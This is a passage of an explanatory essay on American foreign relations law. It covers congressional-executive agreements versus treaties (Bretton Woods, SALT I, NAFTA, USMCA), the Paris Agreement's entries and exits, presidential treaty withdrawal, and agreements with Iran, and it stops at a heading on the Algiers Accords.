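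During the Second World War, many Americans blamed the two-thirds rule for keeping their country out of the League of Nations. On 9 May 1945, the House voted 288 to 88 for a constitutional amendment that would have let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never acted on the amendment, but that July it voted 61 to 16 for a bill to join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Nine days later it consented to the United Nations Charter as a treaty, by 89 to 2.

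In 1945, the law professor Myres McDougal and his co-author Asher Lans offered a theory to support the new practice. They argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that treaties and congressional-executive agreements were "interchangeable instruments of national policy".

### Approval in advance and approval afterwards

In the 1934 tariff law, Congress gave the president permission in advance to negotiate tariff cuts within set limits and put them into effect by proclamation. For Bretton Woods, Congress voted on a finished text.

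When Congress gives permission in advance, the other government knows the president can deliver what he promises. But members of Congress must vote before they know the terms, and a later president may use the permission for deals they did not expect. The most recent general trade law, passed in 2015, again allowed the president to cut many tariffs by up to half. Donald Trump used it for an agreement with Japan in 2019 and another with the European Union in December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

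When Congress votes after an agreement is signed, it has control over the actual terms. It can also delay, amend or defeat the agreement, much as the Senate can with a treaty.

### The SALT I interim agreement

Nixon submitted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences indefinitely, to the Senate alone, and the Senate consented on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. The other part of SALT I, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of each country's long-range missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent limit. Nixon asked both houses to approve it, and the House did so on 18 August by 329 to 7.

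In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected to the unequal limits. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 launchers on land and at sea, 38 per cent more than the 1,710 allowed to the United States. Nixon's officials replied that the United States was ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not count, and in missiles that carried several warheads.

Jackson's amendment to the joint resolution urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. It left the agreement itself unchanged, as any change would have required Soviet consent. The White House supported the amendment, and the Senate adopted it 56 to 35. On 14 September the Senate passed the whole resolution 88 to 2, and the House then accepted the Senate's version.

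The amendment bound neither Nixon nor the Soviet Union, but American negotiators now knew what the Senate would expect from the next agreement. In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each country, and SALT II also set equal limits. Jackson had influenced arms policy with a simple majority, as senators can by attaching conditions to a treaty.

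The Interim Agreement is evidence that a president and both houses once accepted a statute as enough to approve limits on nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that a statute can get round a blocking minority in the Senate. Nixon did not need one for that purpose, since 88 senators voted yes and the agreement would have passed easily as a treaty.

### What 22 U.S.C. § 2573 allows

Nixon was following section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which required either a treaty or a statute for arms limits. Congress has since revised the section. The current version, in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, bars any action under that chapter "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the Article II treaty power or Congress authorises the action by "further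 affirmative legislation".

Presidents have read "obligate" to cover only legally binding promises. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before SALT II was ready. Jimmy Carter's administration and the Soviet government separately stated that they would keep to its limits for the time being. The administration argued that its statement created no obligation and so needed no vote in Congress. Ronald Reagan kept within SALT II's main limits until 1986, although the Senate never consented to that treaty.

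In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* lists informal understandings and unilateral cuts alongside treaties as ways the United States has reduced its nuclear forces. This suggests that a president can accept large limits without Congress, as long as the United States remains legally free to abandon them.

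The section also does not define "militarily significant", so officials can argue that a limit is too minor to count. And it restricts only actions taken under a statute, so a president might claim to be acting on constitutional authority alone. That claim would be weak for a large cut in forces, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and pay for weapons.

The Senate has declared that such limits must come to it as treaties, but its declarations omit the second exception in § 2573. They express the Senate's policy but do not repeal the statute, so majorities of both houses can still authorise a binding arms agreement.

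The executive branch's lawyers went further in 1996. A defence bill would have barred the United States from accepting any substantive change to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty except by another treaty. In response, the Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could authorise the president to change an arms control treaty by executive agreement.

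The opinion treats a treaty as both domestic law and a contract between countries. Congress can override the domestic law with a later statute, but the United States remains bound by its promise to the other parties unless they agree to new terms. A president who has authority from Congress and the consent of the other parties can therefore change both the law and the contract. The opinion cites a precedent from 1784, when Benjamin Franklin and the French foreign minister modified a commercial treaty by exchanging notes.

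The argument is sound within its limits, but the Department of Justice was defending the powers of the executive branch, to which it belongs, and senators did not yield. In 1997 Clinton promised to seek their consent to a change in the treaty's membership.

### NAFTA and the fast track

By the 1960s, governments were negotiating trade rules as well as tariffs, so American negotiators needed more than permission to cut tariff rates. They could sign an agreement on customs valuation or unfair pricing, but Congress had to change the law to carry it out. After a round of trade talks ended in 1967, Congress refused to make the changes needed for two of the resulting agreements. Other governments had good reason to hold back their best offers if Congress might demand changes to the deal.

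Congress answered with the Trade Act of 1974, which created the procedure known as fast track and later as trade promotion authority. It combines instructions in advance with a vote afterwards:

1. Congress passes a law that sets negotiating objectives and an expiry date.
2. The president consults Congress during the talks and, under the 2015 version, notifies it at least 90 days before signing.
3. After signing, the president submits the final text with a bill that approves it and makes the necessary changes to American law.
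4. Committees must act within fixed periods. If they do not, the bill goes to the floor without them.
5. Each house debates the bill for no more than 20 hours and votes yes or no, without amendments. The whole process takes at most 90 days on which Congress is in session.

Bush signed NAFTA with Canada and Mexico in December 1992, a month before he left office. Clinton negotiated additional agreements on labour and the environment to reassure Democrats, but most House Democrats still opposed the bill to implement NAFTA. The House passed it on 17 November 1993 by 234 to 200, with 132 Republicans and 102 Democrats in favour. The Senate approved it three days later by 61 to 38.

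Opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill in the Senate by prolonging debate, so an agreement submitted to both houses without fast track needs 60 votes there for cloture, only seven fewer than a treaty needs if every senator votes. Fast track limits debate, so 51 votes are enough.

The table compares the Senate vote on several congressional-executive agreements with the number of votes a treaty would have required. For Texas and SALT I, the House figures are from the first House vote, before the Senate amended each resolution.

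| Agreement | House | Senate | Votes a treaty would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexation of Texas, 1845 | 120–98 | 27–25 | 35 |
| Annexation of Hawaii, 1898 | 209–91 | 42–21 | 42 |
| Bretton Woods, 1945 | 345–18 | 61–16 | 52 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 329–7 | 88–2 | 60 |
| NAFTA, 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 | 66 |
| World Trade Organization, 1994 | 288–146 | 76–24 | 67 |
| Central America and Dominican Republic trade agreement, 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 | 67 |
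| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, 2019–20 | 385–41 | 89–10 | 66 |

Five of the eight agreements won enough Senate votes to be approved as treaties. NAFTA did not, but its 61 votes would just have been enough to end a filibuster, so fast track probably helped it more by preventing amendments than by preventing a filibuster. The Central American agreement needed both protections. It also passed the House by only two votes, which shows that an agreement taking this route can fail there as well as in the Senate.

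Fast track still depends on 60 Senate votes at one stage, because the law that creates it is an ordinary bill. In June 2015 the Senate voted for cloture on the latest version by 60 to 37, with 60 votes required. The vote took place before there was a final agreement for opponents to attack. The law expired in July 2021, and Congress has not replaced it.

Either house can also suspend the procedure, because each controls its own rules. In April 2008 the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadlines for acting on a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve it until October 2011.

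Members of Congress can still influence a text that they cannot amend. House Democrats delayed the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), NAFTA's successor, until the three governments revised it in December 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* attributes the revision partly to this pressure. Congress approved the revised agreement within weeks.

The United States made 16 comprehensive free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020. Both houses approved all of them, and only the one with Jordan went through without fast track.

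### Can a statute replace a treaty?

NAFTA's 61 Senate votes, short of two-thirds, revived an old constitutional argument. In *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), Bruce Ackerman and David Golove accepted that Americans had once expected important agreements to go to the Senate as treaties, but argued that the events of 1944 and 1945 changed the Constitution without a formal amendment, so that approval by both houses became a full alternative to a treaty. Voters had turned against the two-thirds rule, the House had voted to abolish it, and senators had then agreed to approve Bretton Woods by statute rather than risk losing the rule.

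Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, replied that same year in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*. He argued that the Constitution has its own procedure for amendments, and that neither the Senate nor the states had approved this one. Like Ramsey, he thought a free choice of form would make the Treaty Clause worthless. The clause gives the states an equal voice through the Senate, and he argued that a House vote is no substitute because large states have more members there. He accepted that some lesser agreements need not be treaties but offered no complete test for identifying them.

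Both sides can cite the 1945 House vote. It shows strong public support for majority approval, but the members who voted for an amendment evidently thought one was needed, or at least safer. Ackerman and Golove's argument depends on reading the Senate's later conduct as acceptance of the change, and that conduct is mixed. The Senate approved the United Nations Charter as a treaty in the same month that it approved Bretton Woods, and it has insisted on treaties for most arms control since.

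The case for using a statute is strongest for trade, and it does not depend on what happened in 1945. Article I gives Congress power over foreign commerce and tariffs, and bills to raise revenue must start in the House. If the president and Senate set tariffs by treaty, they would bypass the House on a subject the Constitution assigns to it. Congress also has power over the armed forces, so a similar argument can be made for arms control. The argument is harder to make where Congress has no clear power to legislate.

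Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should replace most treaties with congressional-executive agreements. She found no principled reason to send trade agreements to both houses but human rights agreements only to the Senate. In her view, majorities of both houses represent the public better than two-thirds of the Senate, and a single bill can approve an agreement and give it effect in American law. She also thought other countries could rely more on agreements approved this way, because a president would find it harder to withdraw from one without Congress.

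The disability convention won 61 votes in the Senate in 2012. Under Hathaway's proposal, that would have been enough only if the House, then under Republican control, had also approved the convention.

The Made in the USA Foundation, a group that promotes American products, and the steelworkers' union sued, claiming that NAFTA was void because two-thirds of the Senate had not consented to it. A federal trial court in Alabama upheld the agreement. In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside and ordered the case dismissed. It held that whether a commercial agreement such as NAFTA was a "treaty" was a political question, to be settled by Congress and the president rather than the courts.

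The decision left NAFTA in force but did not declare it constitutional. The court also confined its reasoning to commercial agreements. For an arms agreement, a president could cite the 1972 approval of SALT I as precedent but would have no judicial ruling to rely on.

### Trade deals that Congress did not approve

Presidents have also made many trade agreements without asking either house to approve them. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 1,225, some of which the government had not published. These agreements do not usually change tariff rates, and many deal with narrow matters such as labelling Bolivian spirits. Others are broader, such as the agreement on data, source code and other aspects of digital trade that the first Trump administration signed with Japan in 2019. The administration did not explain what authority it had used.

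Joe Biden's administration argued that Congress had already authorised such agreements in the statute that sets out the duties of the U.S. Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator. The statute gives the office responsibility for negotiations but does not mention concluding agreements. Most of it comes from 1974 and 1988 laws that also created or renewed fast track, with detailed limits on what a president could agree. It would be odd for Congress to impose those limits and, in the same laws, give a trade official unlimited power to avoid them.

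Few court decisions bear on the matter. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement on potato imports, partly because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. In 1974 another appeals court allowed the executive branch to accept promises from foreign steel producers to limit their exports, because the promises were voluntary and unenforceable. A dissenting judge objected that detailed, negotiated quotas were in effect agreements.

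The second Trump administration relied on the same distinction in 2025. It raised tariffs under existing statutes and offered some countries lower rates in exchange for concessions. The published terms with the United Kingdom specified a quota of 100,000 cars at a 10 per cent tariff, but stated that the document was not legally binding. The European Union also described its deal as non-binding. Congress had approved earlier agreements with tariff commitments as specific as these, and critics argued that calling the new deals non-binding let the president avoid a vote.

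Congress objected most clearly in 2023, over a trade agreement with Taiwan that Biden's administration signed on 1 June. The agreement covered customs procedures, regulation, corruption and small businesses, but not tariffs. The administration thought the agreement didn't need a vote in Congress. Members of Congress supported the terms but insisted on approving them, and the bill to do so passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent.

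The law approved the agreement after it was signed and barred any further agreement under the same initiative from taking effect unless Congress passed another law. *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement and Congress Enacts Law* (2023) reports that Congress stated in the law's findings that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress".

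Biden signed the bill on 7 August but said he would treat as non-binding the provisions requiring him to show negotiating texts to committees, wait while members reviewed them and admit members to the American delegation. He did not object to the requirement that Congress approve later agreements, but that requirement applies only to the Taiwan initiative. The law's broader statement about presidential authority is a finding and does not prohibit anything. Congress could pass a similar law for trade agreements in general, but a president could veto it.

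### The 2026 review of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement

Congress also predicted, in the Taiwan law's findings, that its approval would make the agreement durable. The USMCA, which Trump negotiated in his first term, is a hard test of that prediction. Both houses approved it by majorities far above two-thirds, but six years after it took effect, Trump's second administration refused to extend it.

The agreement lasts 16 years, until 1 July 2036, unless the three governments extend it. The first Trump administration wanted it to expire after five years, but Canada and Mexico objected that this would discourage investment, and the longer term was a compromise. The review clause required the three governments to meet on 1 July 2026, when each head of government could confirm a new 16-year term in writing.

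Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to the statement in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The governments must now review the agreement every year until they agree to extend it or its term runs out. They can still extend it at any time, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026).

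Trump did not need a vote in Congress to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) describes no requirement for Congress to approve the decision. The statute that approved the agreement does require the administration to consult two committees and report its position to them at least 180 days before the review. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, briefed them in private in December 2025, though some members wanted a written report.

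It is less clear whether Trump could leave the agreement altogether. Its terms allow any of the three countries to withdraw on six months' notice. The Senate Finance Committee wrote in its report on the approval bill that the United States could not leave without the consent of Congress. The Department of Justice had taken the opposite view of NAFTA in 2018. It reasoned that Congress had approved a text with a withdrawal clause and had not limited the president's use of that clause. The law professor Harold Koh argues for a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires as much approval from Congress as joining it did.

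Past practice gives Koh some support. A scholar cited by the Congressional Research Service studied how the United States ended more than 80 trade agreements and found that fewer than five ended without some basis in an act of Congress. Congress can also address the question when it approves an agreement. Under the 1994 law on the World Trade Organization, Congress's approval ends "if, and only if" a further joint resolution becomes law. The USMCA statute has no such provision.

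Trade within North America became less secure even though the USMCA remained in force. In August 2026 the United States imposed 50 per cent tariffs on certain Canadian products under the Tariff Act of 1930, and Canada responded with measures of its own. Congress had given presidents this and similar powers in separate statutes, and it left those statutes in place when it approved the USMCA. Large statistical comparisons are a better guide than this one case to how long congressional-executive agreements usually last, but a foreign government should also ask what the president can do while an agreement is in force.

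Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, pressed Trump to renew the USMCA when they met in China on 18 November. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reported that Carney described the wider trade talks as "two steps forward, one step back". In early December Greer said the three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit, according to *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (EconoTimes, 2026). If a revised agreement required changes to American law, Congress would have to pass them, and without a new fast-track law senators could amend or filibuster the bill.

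## The Paris Agreement: joined and left by presidential order

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is the main international agreement on climate change. Each member sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and updates it every five years. Barack Obama brought the United States into the agreement without asking either house of Congress to approve it. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again, all without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 Trump also decided to leave the underlying treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

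### Byrd–Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

The older treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, set up yearly negotiations and gave industrial countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. That aim was not binding because the United States insisted that it not be. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote, without opposition, about a month after George H. W. Bush submitted it.

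Senators also asked about later, stricter agreements. The administration answered that it "would expect" to submit any protocol with targets and timetables to the Senate, and the Committee on Foreign Relations wrote in its report that a decision to adopt them would have to come to the Senate. The law professor Jean Galbraith recounts this exchange in *From Treaties to International Commitments*.

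In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate binding emissions limits for industrial countries only. The Senate responded on 25 July 1997 by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised against signing any agreement that limited industrial countries' emissions unless it also limited those of developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

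The resolution had no legal force, and it did not reject all binding limits. According to *Senate Report 105-54*, its supporters described it as a statement of the basic conditions for accepting such limits. Senators who wanted a climate treaty could vote for it alongside senators who hoped no treaty would ever meet those conditions.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 did not meet them. It would have required the United States to bring its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 down to 7 per cent below 1990 levels, but it set no limits for developing countries. *Global Climate Change Treaty* (Fletcher 1998) estimated that, because American emissions were growing, the target meant a cut of 20 to 30 per cent from the level otherwise expected. Clinton's officials thought that credit for forests and other natural stores of carbon would make the cut actually needed much smaller.

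Clinton said he would not submit the Kyoto Protocol until developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. The United States signed it in November 1998, but he never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed it because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would harm the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). The Senate had made the same two objections in its 1997 resolution.

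### Binding procedures and voluntary targets

Obama probably could not have won approval for a climate agreement in Congress, either as a treaty or through an ordinary statute. Late in 2015, majorities of both houses voted to block his limits on power-plant emissions, and only his veto kept them in place.

He could still cut emissions without a new law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court had ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them.

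A political commitment would have been the simplest choice for a president acting alone. But in 2011 governments had agreed that the next climate deal would have "legal force", which Obama's negotiators had accepted in return for a concession. The negotiators therefore needed an agreement that was binding, but only on points that a president could promise without Congress.

| Subject | Binding | Not binding |
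|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Each country must prepare, submit and maintain a target | Reaching the target |
| Transparency | Countries must report on their emissions and progress | |
| Money | Developed countries must help developing ones pay | The amount; a figure of $100 billion a year appears only in a separate decision |

Even the binding financial duty was presented as a continuation of obligations under the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a policy group, explained in *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017) that a government could miss its target, or repeal the rules meant to achieve it, without violating the agreement.

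### "Shall" becomes "should"

On 12 December 2015 the French hosts of the conference distributed what they called the final draft. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed "shall" to "should".

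The law professor Marty Lederman explained the reason the next day in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (2015). He wrote that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, and that American officials apparently believed such an obligation needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate or majorities of both houses. In October the State Department had assured Bob Corker, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding emissions targets.

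The Americans called "shall" a clerical error, but some developing countries did not believe them. *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015) reports that a Malaysian negotiator who led a group that included India said "shall" had been his group's "super red line". After hurried talks on the conference floor, a clerk read out the change in a list of typographical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement.

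Senators had thus changed an international text without voting on it, though how far they forced the change is less certain. *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* (2021) points out that Obama's negotiators had their own reason to want "should", because they opposed stricter duties for rich countries than for poor ones. The legal scholar David Wirth has argued that the Clean Air Act and other existing laws might have let Obama accept binding limits without a vote. A court would probably have declined to decide that question.

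The credible threat of Senate rejection helped the United States get an agreement that didn't need congressional approval. Months before the conference, the French foreign minister told African delegates that Congress would refuse any deal put to it, and that governments had to find a formula that avoided a vote there. Other governments gave way because an agreement without the United States was worth much less to them. A smaller country, or one whose legislature rarely rejects treaties, could not easily have made the same demand.

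### The authority for joining without a vote

The Obama administration called Paris an executive agreement but did not publicly explain exactly which powers it relied on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* notes that the administration cited several powers when it reported the agreement to Congress. Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, which defends the decision, groups them into the president's constitutional powers, statutes such as the Clean Air Act, and the 1992 convention.

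None of these expressly authorised a new climate agreement. Obama argued that the president could already do everything the agreement required, and could make the non-binding promises alone. This resembles his administration's argument for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, but Congress had shown much more opposition to his climate policy.

The Heritage Foundation's *Paris Climate Promise* argued that skipping the Senate broke the executive branch's 1992 promise, because the agreement contained targets and timetables. The objection has some force, since the officials who made that promise had not limited it to binding targets. But senators did not write the promise into their resolution of ratification, as they did with their demands on chemical weapons in 1997, so it did not legally bind Obama.

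### Two entries and two exits

| Step | Dates | Domestic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Obama joined | Signed 22 April 2016; formally accepted 3 September; in force 4 November | Target of 26–28 per cent below 2005 emissions by 2025; the Supreme Court had already suspended the main power-plant rule |
| Trump left | Announced 1 June 2017; notice 4 November 2019; effective 4 November 2020 | The EPA repealed the power-plant rule; the Clean Air Act did not change |
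| Biden rejoined | Signed 20 January 2021; effective 19 February 2021 | Target of 50–52 per cent below 2005 emissions by 2030; Congress passed large clean-energy tax credits in 2022 |
| Trump left again | Ordered 20 January 2025; notice 27 January 2025; effective 27 January 2026 | Congress cut back many of the credits in July 2025; the EPA repealed its main legal finding on greenhouse gases in February 2026 |

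The first exit took more than three years because no member could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump could have left within a year by withdrawing from the 1992 convention, but he chose not to. He could also have claimed that Obama never had the authority to join. According to C2ES's *Could a Future President Reverse U.S. Approval of the Paris Agreement?* (2016), that would have broken international law because other governments may rely on a head of state's acceptance.

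After its first exit, the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days before Biden's decision to rejoin took effect. The three-year bar did not apply to the second exit, which took effect one year after the notice. That exit made the United States the only country to have left twice, according to Gettysburg Connection's *U.S. formally exits Paris Climate Agreement for second time* (2026).

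None of the four steps by itself changed a domestic regulation. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's power-plant rule, the Clean Power Plan, in February 2016, seven months before he formally joined the agreement, and joining did not revive it. Trump ordered a review of the rule before he announced that he would leave the agreement. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the plan's approach of shifting electricity production away from coal, so Obama had less domestic authority than he had assumed.

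Presidents could reverse the country's membership and its target with a signature, but undoing regulations took months or years of formal procedure. Only Congress could cut back the 2022 tax credits, because they were set by statute. State policies were also outside the president's direct control. When Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2019, 25 governors reaffirmed their support for climate action and said their states had adopted or strengthened 29 emissions targets since 2017.

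### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

Obama entered both the Paris Agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without the Senate's consent, and Trump left both. But Trump also left the climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously, so the lack of Senate consent may not explain why Paris was easy to leave.

On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to withdraw from the convention and more than 60 other agreements and organisations. At first it was unclear whether he would formally end membership or just stop taking part. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, and it takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States was therefore still a party in December 2026.

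The withdrawal may change little in practice at first. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* noted that in 2025 the United States had already stayed away from important meetings and failed to submit a required report on its emissions. But only members of the convention may belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wants to return to the agreement will have to rejoin both.

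The United States did stay in the convention longer than in the Paris Agreement. It belonged for more than three decades, and Trump kept the country in throughout his first term. Senate approval may have helped, but the convention also required much less of the United States, so these two cases don't show how much the Senate's vote protected US membership.

### Who may end a treaty?

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. They began to act alone around the turn of the twentieth century, and this became the normal practice.

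In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could recognise the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona and 24 other members of Congress sued. A federal trial court ruled that Carter needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or the approval of both houses. An appeals court reversed that ruling, stressing that the treaty's termination clause did not restrict who could use it.

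The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the elected branches should settle the matter. Lewis Powell thought the case premature because the Senate had not formally opposed Carter. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the Constitution lets a president decide which foreign governments to recognise, reasoning that would not cover most treaties.

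George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Thirty-two members of the House sued. A federal trial court dismissed their suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, in 2002, holding that the members had no right to bring it and that it raised a political question. They did not appeal.

Supporters of presidential power rely heavily on this long practice. They add that the president speaks for the country abroad and can dismiss many officials who needed Senate confirmation. The American Law Institute's 2018 summary of the law, the *Restatement (Fourth)*, accepts that a president may withdraw alone if international law permits it and neither the Senate nor Congress has imposed a limit. Trump's notice under the climate convention appears to meet those conditions.

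Opponents of unilateral withdrawal compare treaties with statutes, which a president cannot repeal alone. They argue that the Treaty Clause would make little sense if a president could withdraw at will from treaties the Senate had approved. Harold Koh's mirror principle would require Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to take part in leaving a treaty. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call the theory compelling but untested. They expect the withdrawal to stand because Congress has not acted and judges avoid such cases.

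Koh goes further in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* and argues that Congress should have a role in leaving Paris too. In his view, Congress had implicitly authorised presidents to make climate agreements but not to withdraw from them. This argument is hard to accept for Paris, because Obama's negotiators designed the agreement so that Congress would not have to approve it.

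The case that a president can withdraw alone is strong when Congress has said nothing, because a century of practice supports it, but much weaker when Congress has set a limit. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley, writing for Reason, accepts that presidents can now end treaties alone but thinks a statute or a condition in the Senate's consent can restrict them. The Department of Justice has taken the opposite view.

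### The 2023 law on NATO

Congress has used such a limit to protect the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded the NATO military alliance. In January 2019, after reports that Trump had discussed leaving, eight senators from both parties proposed barring any president from withdrawing without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. *Leaving the Twilight Zone* quotes their proposal. Congress enacted a similar rule in a defence bill in December 2023, and also barred federal spending on an unauthorised withdrawal.

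Courts judge such disputes with a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. A president's power is greatest with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress has forbidden the action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), the Supreme Court appears to have sided with a president against a foreign policy statute only once, in a 2015 case about recognising foreign states. If a president defied the NATO law, challengers would therefore have a much better case than Goldwater did.

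They might still fail to stop the withdrawal. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before the United States began to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Trump's lawyers said the requirement interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties", and he withdrew the United States in 2020 without complying. A court might again find that nobody had the right to sue. Under international law, a president's notice is normally effective even if it breaks American law, so the allies could not count on a later American court ruling to keep the United States in NATO.

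### Rejoining on the Senate's old consent

The climate convention's own rules make rejoining easy. A country becomes a member 90 days after depositing the required document, and can join Paris 30 days after depositing another. A president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within about four months, if American law did not require a new vote.

Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to joining the convention survives a president's later withdrawal, so a president could use it to rejoin. The Senate's resolution has no expiry date and is not limited to a single period of membership. Any conditions in the original consent would apply again. The Senate could repeal its resolution, and Nevitt and Patel think Congress could also cancel it by statute.

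Scientific American reported that other lawyers doubt the Senate's consent lasts forever. After Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, a Lawfare article considered several ways for Biden to rejoin without a new Senate vote, including relying on the Senate's 1993 consent, and called them all "problematic". Biden did not rejoin, so his administration never tested the argument.

Galbraith's reading fits the wording of the 1992 resolution, but it would let presidents leave and rejoin a treaty repeatedly based on one old vote. Senators who consented decades earlier may not have expected that, and the treaty's effects may have changed since. A president could avoid the dispute by asking the Senate to consent again or both houses to pass a statute. The Center for Biological Diversity considers a new two-thirds vote nearly impossible. A president could also try to rejoin the convention by executive agreement,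 as Obama did with Paris, and a successor could then leave it again.

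## Three agreements with Iran: 1981, 2015 and 2026

Three presidents have made major agreements with Iran without asking the Senate for its consent. Jimmy Carter's Algiers Accords freed 52 American hostages in January 1981, Barack Obama's nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme, and Donald Trump signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2026 to end a war. Carter's agreement bound both countries under international law, while the 2015 and 2026 agreements were political commitments.

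| | Algiers Accords | Nuclear deal | Islamabad memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 January 1981 | 14 July 2015 | 17 June 2026 |
| Form | Sole executive agreement | Political commitment | Political commitment |
| Iran's main promise | Free the hostages | Limit uranium enrichment and accept inspections | Let ships through the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear programme as it was |
| Main American promise | Return frozen assets and end lawsuits | Lift nuclear sanctions | Lift a naval blockade and waive oil sanctions |
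| Outcome | Still in force | The United States left on 8 May 2018 | Trump called the ceasefire deal "over" on 8 July 2026 |

### How the Algiers Accords ended private lawsuits

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian government property. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets presidents control foreign property in a declared emergency. American companies with claims against Iran sued, hoping to collect from the frozen property. The Treasury allowed courts to "attach" Iranian assets (reserve them for a plaintiff who wins) but kept the right to cancel that permission.

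Iran would not negotiate directly with the United States, so Algeria mediated. Under the Accords, the United States had to return most of the frozen assets, cancel the attachments and end the companies' lawsuits. The companies could take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, with three judges from each country and three from elsewhere. Iran left $1 billion of its returned assets in an account to pay companies that won, and it had to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

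Private American claimants filed about 4,700 claims, and the tribunal ordered Iran to pay them more than $2.5 billion. Companies could no longer sue in American courts, but the tribunal had money set aside to pay its awards. The former hostages fared worse, because the Accords barred them from suing Iran over their captivity and American courts dismissed the suits they brought anyway. In December 2015, Congress created a fund to pay them up to $10,000 for each day of captivity.

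### Why the Supreme Court upheld Carter's agreement

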